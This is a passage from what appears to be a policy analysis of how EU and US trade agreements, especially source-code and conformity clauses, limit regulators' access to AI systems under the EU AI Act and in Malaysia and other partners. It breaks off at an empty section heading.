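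The response to a separate request for documents lends some support to this account. In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked for everything DG Trade had sent or received about the AI Act since April 2021. The Commission identified 14 documents and withheld all or part of four. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* (2024), the Commission argued that disclosure could help the countries with which the EU was negotiating digital trade rules. The Commission released more in September 2024, after the act had passed and some of the talks had ended. The refusal suggests that the Commission's papers on the AI Act contained arguments that a trade partner could have used against it.

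Jones and colleagues state flatly that the EU had to reduce its regulatory ambitions to keep the act consistent with its source-code commitments. Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) makes the same claim in *Digital Trade Agreements*, a paper for the digital rights network EDRi. But both rely on Bertuzzi's report, which relies on the documents Irion obtained, so neither provides independent confirmation.

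### From the 2021 proposal to Article 74(13)

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already restricted access to source code. Under Article 64, market surveillance authorities (the national regulators that check products on the market) could see a high-risk system's code if they needed it to assess compliance and gave their reasons. The outside bodies that certify some systems before sale could see it on the same terms.

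The final version is Article 74(13), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. It keeps both requirements and adds that other methods must have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". Suppose a French authority suspects that a Singaporean company's credit-scoring software unfairly rejects people from certain districts. To read the code, it would have to take these steps:

1. Examine the documentation and data that the company provides, and test or audit the system with them.
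2. Show that these checks have been exhausted or could not settle the question.
3. Show that the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy.
4. Send the company a request that sets out these reasons.
5. Keep whatever it receives confidential.

The second step is likely to cause the most argument, because a company can nearly always suggest another test. But because of the word "or", the authority need not run every conceivable test if it can explain why those it ran were inadequate. No authority seems to have tried this, since the act's duties for most high-risk systems do not apply yet.

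The final act no longer gives outside certification bodies access to source code. They can examine the trained model and its parameters instead, but only after other means have failed. The loss may be small, because a model's parameters usually reveal more about its behaviour than the code used to train it.

It is unclear which of these limits the Commission's trade department, DG Trade, secured. Commission departments comment on one another's drafts before a proposal is published, so DG Trade may have influenced the 2021 text. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that legislators scaled back their plans after DG Trade had warned negotiators of a conflict, which would mean its influence came later. The most important addition, the exhaustion requirement, appeared in the version that the member states' governments agreed in December 2022. The governments may have been following the same trade advice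 or may have wanted to protect their own software companies.

Article 74(13) protects more companies than the treaties do. The EU's promises to Britain and Japan cover only software owned by British or Japanese persons, but the article applies equally to American, Chinese and French providers. The source-code clause in the Singapore agreement is less strict than Article 74(13) because it does not require regulators to try other tests before they demand code. The EU could therefore drop that requirement from the AI Act without breaching the Singapore agreement, though its older promise to Britain might still be an obstacle.

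### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 92 gives the Commission itself a broader power to evaluate general-purpose models. It may do so when the information a provider has supplied is not enough to assess its compliance with the act, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article does not require the Commission to exhaust other tests first.

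Under draft rules from March 2026, a decision requesting access would have to specify the components the Commission wants and the technical means of providing them. The components could include the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Commission could bring in independent experts, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reports that providers would have at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings. The draft lists source code and weights separately, which suggests that the Commission does not regard weights as a kind of source code. If so, the EU would find it awkward to argue the opposite in a trade dispute.

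National authorities can benefit indirectly from the Commission's powers. An authority that cannot get the information it needs about the general-purpose model behind a hiring tool, for example, can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The office can then enforce access and has 30 days to pass on the information it considers relevant.

The EU's treaties may help explain why Article 92 is less restrictive. Most leading general-purpose models outside China come from American companies, and the EU has no treaty clause on source code with the United States. Timing may matter as much, because legislators settled most of the rules on general-purpose models in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made them more worried about what these models could do.

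### Did the trade commitment change the law?

The evidence of a demand is unusually good because one Commission department asked another to change this particular law. The published documents don't mention any threat from another state. The drafters faced legal pressure instead, because a trade partner that thought the act breached its agreement could have started a dispute under that agreement. DG Trade also had some leverage as one of the departments the Commission consults on its proposals.

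The rule did become narrower, but the trade commitment is not the only possible explanation. BSA, a lobby group for the global software industry, was campaigning against access to source code at the same time. It argued that such access would endanger trade secrets and require a very high level of technical understanding of each system (Newman, 2024, *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access*). Many governments would have found that argument persuasive without any treaty. The trade commitment probably contributed to the limits, but the documents do not show that the act would have allowed broader access without it.

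This is a form of regulatory chill, although it came from the EU's own legal caution rather than a fear of tariffs. The public learned about it only because Irion requested the documents.

### How much regulators lose

A defender of the conditions can argue that they require little more than good practice. Since a leak cannot be undone, it makes sense to start with less intrusive checks. Testing may also reveal more than reading the code. The code that trains a credit-scoring model may look ordinary even if the finished model has learned to reject people from poor districts. A regulator could discover this by submitting thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's address.

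Irion's (2021) own recommendations partly support this view. She favoured external audits of an AI system's input data and outputs through purpose-built interfaces, and worried that source-code clauses would also protect those interfaces. The final act reduces that danger in Europe by giving authorities access to training and testing data, including through APIs where appropriate.

Ruiz Diaz (2025), in *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement*, a study for the Left group in the European Parliament, describes an Italian case in which investigators tested the mobile apps that a delivery company used to allocate work and rate its couriers. They had no access to the source code, but their forensic tests found potential privacy violations, and Italy's data protection authority issued an order against the company. Ruiz Diaz considers this work too painstaking to repeat for many companies.

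Behavioural tests are less reliable when a product can detect that it is being tested. EDRi's *EU – Japan trade agreement undermines algorithmic transparency* (2018) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. Reading the software could have exposed this, but a different behavioural test, which measured the cars' emissions on the road, first revealed the discrepancy. The case supports more varied testing at least as much as reading code.

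The stronger reason for keeping access to code is that regulators need a way to resolve doubts when tests give conflicting answers. Jones and colleagues add that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public unjustified confidence in a system. Article 74(13) does allow access when tests conflict, but a harmful system may remain in use during the delay.

### The dispute over newer EU agreements

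The EU has continued to sign agreements with source-code clauses since the AI Act passed. On 13 November 2025 the European Parliament approved the Singapore agreement and rejected a motion to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with EU law, according to EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*. The agreement is now in force. EDRi had opposed it alongside European consumer groups and trade unions. In a joint statement published by the European consumer organisation BEUC (2025), they warned that authorities might struggle to establish whether a Singaporean system for credit scoring or hiring discriminated.

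Like the North American agreement, the Singapore agreement does not define source code. Ruiz Diaz argues that a broad reading of the term would give AI companies a new kind of protection that intellectual property law does not provide. The critics also distrust the exceptions. Domínguez de Olazábal cites a review that found governments had succeeded in only 2 of 48 attempts to use the general exceptions in WTO agreements.

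The Commission replies that the exceptions give regulators the access they need and that the agreement is consistent with EU digital law. Ruiz Diaz, who reports this answer, complains that the Commission has never explained its reasoning in detail.

The text of the agreement supports the Commission on several points. The 2-in-48 record concerns exceptions under which a government must usually prove that its measure is necessary. The Singapore agreement's exception for regulators instead says that nothing in the article "shall affect" their right to demand code for an inspection that enforces a law with a legitimate public aim. Proportionality is mentioned only in a separate exception for opening up digital markets, although EDRi says that the exceptions remain subject to proportionality tests. The agreement also creates no rights for private companies, so a Singaporean developer could not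 cite it in a European court to resist an inspection.

The critics have a stronger case about who can use the exception. It covers only official bodies and certifiers acting for them, so a law that gave couriers' unions or university researchers a right to inspect a foreign company's code might breach the agreement. The list of legitimate aims for which regulators may demand code is also incomplete. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in an opinion on the South Korean agreement (EDPS (2025)), recommended adding the protection of personal data.

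EDRi also fears that the agreement will lock in today's rules, because a stricter AI law passed later could breach it. Either side can withdraw on six months' notice, but the EU would be reluctant to give up the whole agreement over one clause. In May 2026 the European Parliament voted by 527 to 62 to ask the Commission to consider AI's effects on workers' rights when it assesses trade agreements (Agence Europe, *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*). The EU-Japan Business Round Table (2026) wants the clauses to spread further and called for a WTO ban on requiring access to source code and algorithms.

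The EU's partners accept the same limits. In the text of the EU–India trade agreement, published in February 2026, India promises not to demand source code. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* argues that the exceptions are narrow and mostly apply after something has gone wrong, which could leave Indian regulators unable to audit algorithms in advance.

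## US reciprocal trade agreements with Malaysia, Indonesia and eight other partners

The ten US agreements on reciprocal trade contain a source-code clause similar to those in the EU's agreements with Britain, Japan and Singapore, along with several other clauses that could limit AI rules. The EU's source-code clauses bind both sides, whereas nearly all the digital obligations in the US agreements fall on the partner alone. Malaysia was among the first to sign, on 26 October 2025. The other partners are Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan and Taiwan.

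### What Malaysia gave and received

President Trump announced a 24% "reciprocal" tariff on Malaysian goods in April 2025 and lowered it to 19% that August, while the agreement was being negotiated, according to *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026). The agreement gave Malaysia a written commitment to the 19% rate it already had. It also cut the reciprocal tariff to zero on certain listed products, according to USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

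Malaysia gave much more, including better access for American chemicals, machinery, cars, pork and rice, and a promise not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals to the United States. It also agreed to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. On digital policy, it agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6% of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund. According to CCIA, Malaysia also promised to repeal or suspend an order that would have sent all lookups of internet addresses through Malaysian servers.

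The digital section of the *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) has five articles, and four of them bind only Malaysia. The fifth bars both countries from charging customs duties on electronic transmissions. Argentina and Taiwan also obtained that promise from the United States, but in the other seven agreements only the partner gives up the right to charge these duties. Malaysian AI developers, unlike Canadian ones, have no treaty promise that American regulators will not demand their source code as a condition of sale.

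A defender of the deal could reply that the United States lowered tariffs in return and had few digital barriers to remove. Taiwan's agreement affirms that the United States has no discriminatory digital measures against Taiwan, but this describes the position at signing and does not stop the United States from adopting such measures later.

### Discrimination against American AI services

Article 3.2 bars Malaysia from discriminating against American digital services, which would include a chatbot or a model that customers reach through an API. All ten agreements have a version of this promise. Bangladesh's version mentions digital products but not digital services, so Bangladesh could argue that its promise does not cover an online chatbot.

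Malaysia also obtained a footnote stating that it "has the right to regulate in the public interest". The other partners' clauses, as CCIA reproduces them, include no such statement. The footnote doesn't exempt public-interest rules from the ban on discrimination. If Malaysia required safety tests for American models but not Chinese ones, Washington could accept Malaysia's right to regulate and still object to the unequal treatment. The footnote would be more useful if a neutrally worded law happened to affect mostly American developers, because Malaysia could cite the footnote as evidence that both sides expected ordinary regulation to continue.

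Eight of the agreements contain a separate promise about services. Ecuador's restricts regulators the most. Ecuador must "refrain from imposing new barriers that restrict U.S. services suppliers", and the promise is not limited to barriers that treat those suppliers worse than others. If Ecuador required a licence for every AI tutoring service, whether the company was Ecuadorian, Chinese or American, the United States could call the requirement a new barrier even though it would not discriminate.

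Malaysia instead agreed to give the United States any services commitment that it makes to another trading partner, except those under the agreements of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). CCIA describes this as a promise about future commitments, but the article also covers those Malaysia "has made". American companies would therefore benefit from Malaysia's services commitments under the successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, even though the United States left the original pact in 2017.

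Malaysia's next large trade deal may be with the EU. Malaysian trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani expects to finish negotiations by June 2027, according to The Star's *Malaysia-EU FTA to be finalised by next June, says MITI minister* (2026). If Malaysia promised European companies that it would not limit the number of foreign AI services in its market, American companies would receive the same promise without the United States having to offer anything in return.

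### Moving data abroad

Malaysia must ensure that companies can transfer data "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections, for the conduct of business". The main text defines neither "trusted" nor "appropriate". A rule requiring hospitals to remove patients' names before sending records abroad to train a model looks like an appropriate protection. A ban on sending any patient records abroad would be harder to defend, and Malaysia could hardly argue that the United States is not a trusted destination.

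Most of the other agreements contain similar wording, but only Indonesia's mentions protections. Indonesia also promised not to require companies to process data within the country, particularly in finance, as long as its authorities have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to data held abroad. An Indonesian AI regulator could use this condition to demand immediate access to the records of an American company's lending model, even if the company keeps them in Oregon.

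Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala and Indonesia also agreed to treat the United States as a country with adequate data protection, which allows companies to send personal data there without further approval. Ecuador promised to try to do so by the end of 2026. These governments have given up one way to influence how American developers use their citizens' data, since they can no longer withhold that status until American privacy law improves.

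Bangladesh made an unusual commitment to ensure that comments from the US government and American companies are "duly considered" when it drafts or revises its Personal Data Protection Ordinance. It does not have to follow those comments. The agreement includes no similar requirement to consider comments from Bangladeshi privacy groups.

The table compares the terms that differ most, using the texts that CCIA reproduces.

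| Partner | Treatment of US service companies | Data transfers | Safety and other tests on US goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Same services commitments as other trade partners, except within ASEAN | Allowed, with appropriate protections | No additional tests if goods meet US or international rules |
| Indonesia | No new discriminatory barriers | Allowed, with appropriate protection; US treated as adequate | As Malaysia; accredited US bodies may also test electronics |
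| Cambodia | No new discriminatory barriers | Free | As Malaysia |
| Jordan | No new discriminatory barriers | Free | As Malaysia |
| Argentina | No new discriminatory barriers | US treated as adequate | As Malaysia |
| Bangladesh | No discrimination, subject to its reservations in other trade agreements | Accepts an international privacy certificate | As Malaysia, if a government or accredited laboratory certified the goods |
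| Taiwan | No new discriminatory barriers | Free | No additional tests if the US rules match international standards |
| Ecuador | No new barriers that restrict US companies | Free; will try to treat US as adequate | As Taiwan |
| El Salvador | No clause | Free; US treated as adequate | Must remove duplicate or unnecessary tests |
| Guatemala | No clause | Free; US treated as adequate | Must remove duplicate or unnecessary tests |

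### Access to source code and model weights

Article 3.4 of Malaysia's agreement is broader than the North American source-code clause. It bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code under the North American agreement. Malaysia's agreement covers weights that a company keeps secret whether or not they are source code, because they are proprietary knowledge on any ordinary reading. Unpublished details of the model's training data probably are too.

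The exception for regulators is narrower than the ban. It lets a regulator or court demand "the source code of software, or an algorithm expressed in that source code" for a specific investigation, inspection or similar proceeding. It doesn't mention weights, training data or other proprietary knowledge. If a Malaysian regulator were investigating an American hiring model that seemed to reject older applicants, the exception, read literally, would let it demand the training code but not the weights, although it would probably learn more from the weights.

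Malaysia would have two reasonable answers. First, the ban applies only to access that a company must give "as a condition for doing business", and an order in a single investigation may not be such a condition. Second, it would be odd to let an investigator read a company's source code but not inspect the model that the code produced. Those arguments might well persuade a neutral judge, but the agreement does not provide for one. The other nine agreements have the same gap between the ban and the exception. The drafters could have closed it by repeating the ban's full list in the exception.

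The article also bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to use or favour "a particular technology". This could affect rules on labelling AI-generated images. If Malaysia required a label that software can detect, each company could choose its own method. A requirement to use one named watermarking system would be much more likely to breach the article.

Malaysia secured more exceptions than any other partner. It may demand access to software used in critical infrastructure, to the extent necessary to keep that infrastructure working. It could therefore examine an American AI system that balances the load on its power grid, even without a specific investigation. The article also does not apply to measures taken for "prudential reasons", which include the soundness of financial companies and the safety of payment systems. Because this exception covers the whole article, a financial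 regulator could use it to examine a bank's credit-scoring model, including its weights.

Another exception allows Malaysia to require changes to source code so that software complies with its laws. For instance, a regulator could order a company to alter a chatbot that gave illegal medical advice, although the exception refers to changing source code and the fix might involve retraining the model's weights. The law being enforced must be consistent with the agreement.

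Malaysia's article does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry can insist on access to the systems it buys. CCIA writes that most of the agreements have this exclusion, but among the clauses it quotes, only those for Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia contain it. CCIA notes that Jordan's agreement lacks the exclusion. A Jordanian hospital could still negotiate for access as an ordinary customer, but a national rule requiring access in every public contract might breach the agreement.

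### Testing goods that contain AI

Malaysia's conformity clause, Article 2.2, is almost the same as Jordan's. It therefore covers American goods that contain AI, such as surgical robots, cars and toys, but not an AI model that Malaysians use through a website. The services and non-discrimination articles would still apply to that model.

The article may have its greatest effect on medical devices and vehicles. According to USTR's summary, Malaysia will also accept US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) marketing authorizations for medical devices and allow in cars built to US safety standards. If the FDA has authorized a scanner that uses AI to find tumours, Malaysia would have little room to require its own test before import. Malaysia might have good reason to want such a test, because a model trained mainly on American patients may be less accurate for Malaysians.

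American car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no government laboratory approves each model before sale. Malaysia must "facilitate the acceptance" of American compliance procedures for goods that do not need outside testing under US rules. For a car with automated driving software, that could mean accepting the manufacturer's own declaration of compliance.

The article's effect is less clear when the United States has no standard for the risk that concerns Malaysia. An American talking toy may meet every US rule on choking hazards and batteries, while no US rule covers what its chatbot says to children. The United States could argue that the toy complies with all applicable standards, so Malaysia cannot add a test. Malaysia could respond that the article mainly targets duplicate or unnecessary testing, and that a test of the chatbot would not duplicate anything. The wording favours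 the American reading because it refers to "additional" requirements, not just duplicate ones.

Malaysia could still regulate such products in other ways, because its commitment under the article concerns the conditions on which goods enter the country. It could require hospitals to monitor an AI scanner's mistakes, or order a product off the market after it caused harm, as long as it treated local and foreign products alike. It could also regulate the online service that produces the toy's answers separately from the toy itself. The agreement does not specify how to classify a product whose behaviour depends on a model running in another country.

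### Publishing and consulting on draft rules

An annex contains Malaysia's promises about how it makes rules. Malaysia must publish drafts and consider comments on them, announce planned regulations in advance, review existing ones, and use risk assessments and high-quality data where appropriate. The duty to publish drafts applies only "under normal circumstances".

Many governments already publish draft rules for comment, and doing so may improve an AI law. Malaysian researchers and consumer groups would see a draft at the same time as OpenAI or Google. But a company with a large policy department can respond to more drafts than a volunteer group can. The duty to announce plans in advance also lets the US government object before officials have written a text. The phrase "normal circumstances" should allow Malaysia to act quickly if, for example, criminals began using a newly released model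 to attack its banks.

Most of the other agreements impose similar duties. Argentina has three years after its agreement takes effect to begin publishing drafts and holding consultations. Ecuador and Taiwan rely on rules they accepted in earlier arrangements with the United States.

### Promises that only Cambodia or Indonesia made

Cambodia promised, in a clause that CCIA reproduces, not to adopt competition rules for digital markets that restrict American commerce "unreasonably or unjustifiably". The wording is close to that of Section 301, which lets the United States act against foreign practices that are unreasonable or unjustifiable and burden or restrict its commerce. Cambodia has in effect accepted an American legal test as a limit on its own competition law, and the enforcement article lets the United States decide for itself whether Cambodia has failed it.

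The clause could affect AI if Cambodia wanted to stop a dominant phone maker from favouring its own AI assistant, or to make a large platform share data with smaller developers. It would not ordinarily affect safety tests, because they are not competition rules. No other agreement on reciprocal trade has a similar clause. CCIA, whose members include companies that such competition laws would regulate, considers its absence from the other agreements a gap.

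Indonesia promised not to make American "platform services" support local news organizations through paid licences, data sharing or profit sharing. A law that made search engines pay newspapers would plainly conflict with that promise. It is uncertain whether the promise would also protect an AI company that trained a chatbot on Indonesian news articles. Indonesia could argue that a chatbot is not a platform service and that paying for training material is a matter of copyright, not support for the press.

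Indonesia also exempted American companies and goods from its local content requirements, which make companies use a minimum share of Indonesian parts or labour. If it later required AI services to run partly on Indonesian hardware or models, it would probably have to exempt American providers.

### Agreements with other countries

Article 3.3 requires Malaysia to consult Washington before entering a new digital trade agreement "with another country that jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". The duty applies only to such agreements, and Malaysia does not need American approval.

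The sentence is ambiguous about whether Malaysia's agreement with another country or that country itself "jeopardizes" American interests. On the first reading, a deal with the EU might require consultation if it committed Malaysia to rules that hurt American AI companies. On the second, the article would probably apply to China but not to the EU. The US-Malaysia agreement also does not define "essential U.S. interests". A cautious Malaysian government would consult in doubtful cases, since consulting is easier than handling a dispute.

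A separate article makes it riskier for Malaysia to ignore American objections. If Malaysia signs a bilateral free trade agreement or a preferential economic agreement with such a country, and consultations fail, the United States may end its agreement with Malaysia and restore the April 2025 tariff rate of 24%. Jordan's agreement is stricter about digital deals. The United States may terminate it if Jordan signs a digital trade agreement that jeopardizes essential American interests, and the paragraph granting this right doesn't mention consultation.

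These clauses could discourage countries from adopting common AI rules through trade agreements. Suppose the EU offered Malaysian AI products easier access to its market if Malaysia adopted testing requirements like those in the AI Act. The US government might regard the offer as a threat to American developers. Malaysia could still accept, but it would have to weigh better access to the European market against a possible increase in US tariffs on its exports.

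### How the United States can enforce the promises

If the United States believed that a Malaysian AI law broke the agreement, it would consult Malaysia where practicable and could then act under its own law. Under the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements, each side should also consult in good faith and look for a solution that satisfies both. However, no tribunal would decide whether a penalty was proportionate.

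The Supreme Court has ruled out the emergency law as a basis for tariffs, so such action would probably require an investigation under Section 301. A treaty promise makes that investigation easier to justify, because the statute lists breach of a trade agreement as a ground for action. USTR could cite an article that Malaysia had signed rather than having to show that an AI law was unreasonable, although Malaysia might dispute what the article meant.

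Malaysia could also act under its own law if it thought the United States had broken a promise, but this would have less effect than US action because Malaysia sells far more goods to the United States than it buys from it. Malaysia might do better to leave the agreement, which either country can end on 180 days' notice. Leaving would free Malaysia from every clause, but it would also lose whatever tariff treatment depended on the agreement.

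Bangladesh's agreement has the harshest enforcement article. It lets the United States restore the April 2025 tariff, which was 37% for Bangladesh, on some or all Bangladeshi goods, and gives Bangladesh no matching right.

Indonesia's agreement also lets either side request consultations if imports surge or the bilateral trade deficit grows. Argentina and Ecuador use their existing trade councils with the United States to discuss problems, which may settle minor disputes before they lead to tariffs. Cambodia's enforcement article is the only one of the ten that does not expressly preserve the right to impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices. The omission probably gives Cambodia little protection, since the article still permits action under domestic law.

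### The argument over Malaysia's sovereignty

Critics in Malaysia, including the former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, argued that the government had surrendered sovereignty by signing. Their best evidence is in the articles on economic security. If the United States restricts imports from another country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. Malaysia must also align with American export controls, including those on advanced computer chips.

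Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) describes a milder agreement. MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* presents the deal as a way to protect exports and jobs in electronics, palm oil and rubber after the United States raised tariffs on countries with large trade surpluses. The ministry says the two countries will align standards "where possible" and "without compromising national laws or sovereignty".

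The agreement's text partly supports the ministry. The duty to match American restrictions applies to a "shared" security concern, and Washington cannot set a timetable without Malaysia's consent. Several promises apply only "in accordance with" Malaysian law. Malaysia kept its right to regulate in the public interest and can withdraw. The agreement also recognizes each country's rights under WTO rules to protect its security and pursue other public policy aims, although it does not clearly make those rights exceptions to its own digital articles.

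The ministry's phrase "where possible" is harder to reconcile with Article 2.2, under which Malaysia "shall allow" American goods to enter without additional conformity requirements. For AI, the critics' argument is strongest where Malaysia might want a rule that the United States does not have. Malaysia remains legally free to write such a rule, but the United States could treat it as a breach, and Malaysia could not appeal to an independent body.

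### Which agreements are in force

None of the ten agreements took effect on signing, because the United States and each partner must first exchange notices. CCIA's comparison, last updated in August 2026, lists the required notices but does not record any exchange. Malaysia had not exchanged notices with the United States by late July, and it does not appear to have ratified its agreement since. That agreement would take effect 60 days after the exchange.

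Malaysia's government has not hurried to ratify the agreement. The country's trade with the United States grew by 10.1% in the first four months of 2026 without ratification, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July Johari promised to assess the agreement and consult members of parliament before a decision, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Delay also postpones some of the obligations, because Malaysia would have two years from ratification to close gaps in its laws on forced labour and excess industrial capacity, Johari said in Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026).

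The Supreme Court's ruling in February removed much of what the partners had bargained for. It ended the reciprocal tariffs, including Malaysia's 19% rate, and a temporary 10% levy applied to countries with or without agreements. For about five months, Malaysia's agreement gave it little visible tariff advantage over its neighbours.

A small advantage for signatories returned on 24 July, when the United States imposed Section 301 duties over forced labour. Yusof reports that Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia received a rate of 10%, while Thailand, Vietnam, Singapore and the Philippines received 12.5%. Only the first three had signed agreements on reciprocal trade. Malaysia's agreement probably contributed to its lower rate, which depends on labour reforms it promised in the agreement, including a ban on importing goods made with forced labour.

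Governments continued to make new deals after the ruling. Jordan concluded its agreement five months later. On 17 November in Manila, Trump and Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, confirmed plans for another, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026). International Business Times' *Trump Announces Thailand Tariff Pledge. $2.6 Billion In Farm Deals* (2026) reported the same day that the two countries had yet to sign or implement it.

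Malaysia has tried to hold the United States to the 19% tariff rate in their agreement. On 25 November USTR proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods as part of its investigation into excess manufacturing capacity. The total could reach 28%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). Johari insisted that the total should not exceed 19% and said Malaysia should keep the benefit of having signed early, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026).

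Johari's legal case is weak. The agreement caps only the reciprocal tariff, and Article 7.4 allows either side to impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices, which is the stated purpose of the new tariffs. Malaysia also has not ratified the agreement, which makes it awkward to rely on. His political argument is better. Under the same proposals, Singapore would face a ceiling of 10% if it concluded an agreement, so a country that signed in 2025 might pay more than one that waited.

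The proposal also shows how an unratified agreement can influence policy. Malaysiakini reports that USTR is considering a rate of up to 25%, instead of 18%, if it finds the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. USTR expects to set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027. The investigation concerns factories, and USTR has not publicly tied the rate to any Malaysian AI rule. But the digital articles are among the commitments it can review, so a Malaysian ministry planning to inspect American AI models would have a strong reason to wait until the tariff is settled.

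## The EU AI Act under US tariff pressure

The EU has a far larger market than Malaysia, and its framework deal with Washington is not a binding trade agreement, so it can more easily keep rules that American companies dislike. Even so, it has postponed a large part of the AI Act. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, by at least a year. The timing of the delay, after a long series of American tariff threats, suggests a concession, but most of the threats concerned other EU laws, and the EU kept its rules for general-purpose models even though the US government had objected to them in writing.

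### The American campaign against the code of practice

The act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Because the act states these duties in general terms, the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice with the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can more easily show that it obeys the law.

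American officials criticized European AI regulation while experts were still drafting the code of practice. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code. That letter is the clearest known American demand about the AI Act itself.

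The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late, despite the letter. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to assess whether a model could help someone build biological weapons or could escape human control, and normally to bring in outside evaluators. Two days after publication, Trump threatened a 30% tariff on EU goods from 1 August. The duties on new general-purpose models still began on 2 August, as the 2024 law required. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

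The code had become less strict during drafting. The March 2025 version, for example, made it optional to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. That version came after Vance's speech but a month before Bloomberg reported the American letter. Technology companies had been asking for a lighter code since the first draft, so their lobbying explains the change at least as well as American pressure does.

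Another event that winter shows that timing can be misleading. In the same week as Vance's speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among EU legislators. The decision was part of its annual work programme, which takes longer than a few days to prepare, so the speech can hardly have caused it.

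### What the EU promised in August 2025

Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen settled the tariff dispute in Turnberry, Scotland, in late July 2025. Their deal avoided the 30% tariff and EU countermeasures on up to €93 billion of American exports, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The two sides set out the details on 21 August in the Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The United States agreed to charge a 15% tariff on most EU goods, or its ordinary tariff where that was higher. The EU said it intended to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods and buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

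The two sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. Neither side would charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content and other risks to users.

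The omission is probably deliberate. The statement names the laws the EU agreed to reconsider: the deforestation regulation, the carbon border levy and two directives on corporate sustainability. The negotiators had also argued about digital rules. TRT World's *EU resists US pressure on digital law in trade deal talks* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the statement was being delayed partly by a disagreement over the phrase "non-tariff barriers", which the American side said included the EU's digital rules.

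The word "unjustified" let both sides keep their positions. The Commission can say the AI Act is a justified safety law and therefore not covered, while American officials can call any costly part of it unjustified. Covington expected conflicting readings because the framework has no binding legal text.

The statement could affect AI testing in a smaller way. The two sides agreed to "facilitate conformity assessments to cover additional industrial sectors". If they later extended this to machinery or medical devices, an American laboratory might certify that a surgical robot meets the AI Act's requirements. That would change who runs the test but leave the European standard in place, so it would be a smaller concession than Malaysia's conformity clause.

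### Threats and talks before the amendment

Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or platform rules he considered discriminatory. In early September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for breaking antitrust rules on online advertising. Trump responded by threatening a Section 301 investigation (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*).

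The news service MLex had reported days earlier that the Commission was holding back the Google fine because its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. The United States had not yet lowered its tariff on European cars. If the report is right, trade talks delayed the EU's enforcement of a digital law, although the Commission imposed the fine soon afterwards.

On 7 November 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering a pause for parts of the AI Act. A senior EU official told the newspaper that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the act and other digital rules. "Engaging" could mean anything from informing American diplomats of a plan to negotiating its contents with them. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November.

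American officials wanted more than the proposal. The following Monday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met EU ministers in Brussels and asked for more "balanced" technology rules in exchange for lower tariffs on steel and aluminium, according to Reuters' *US demands ‘balanced’ EU digital rules before it cuts steel tariffs*. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. Lutnick's demand is only weak evidence that the amendment was not part of a completed exchange for tariff relief, because negotiators often accept one concession and immediately ask for the next.

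### What the amendment changed

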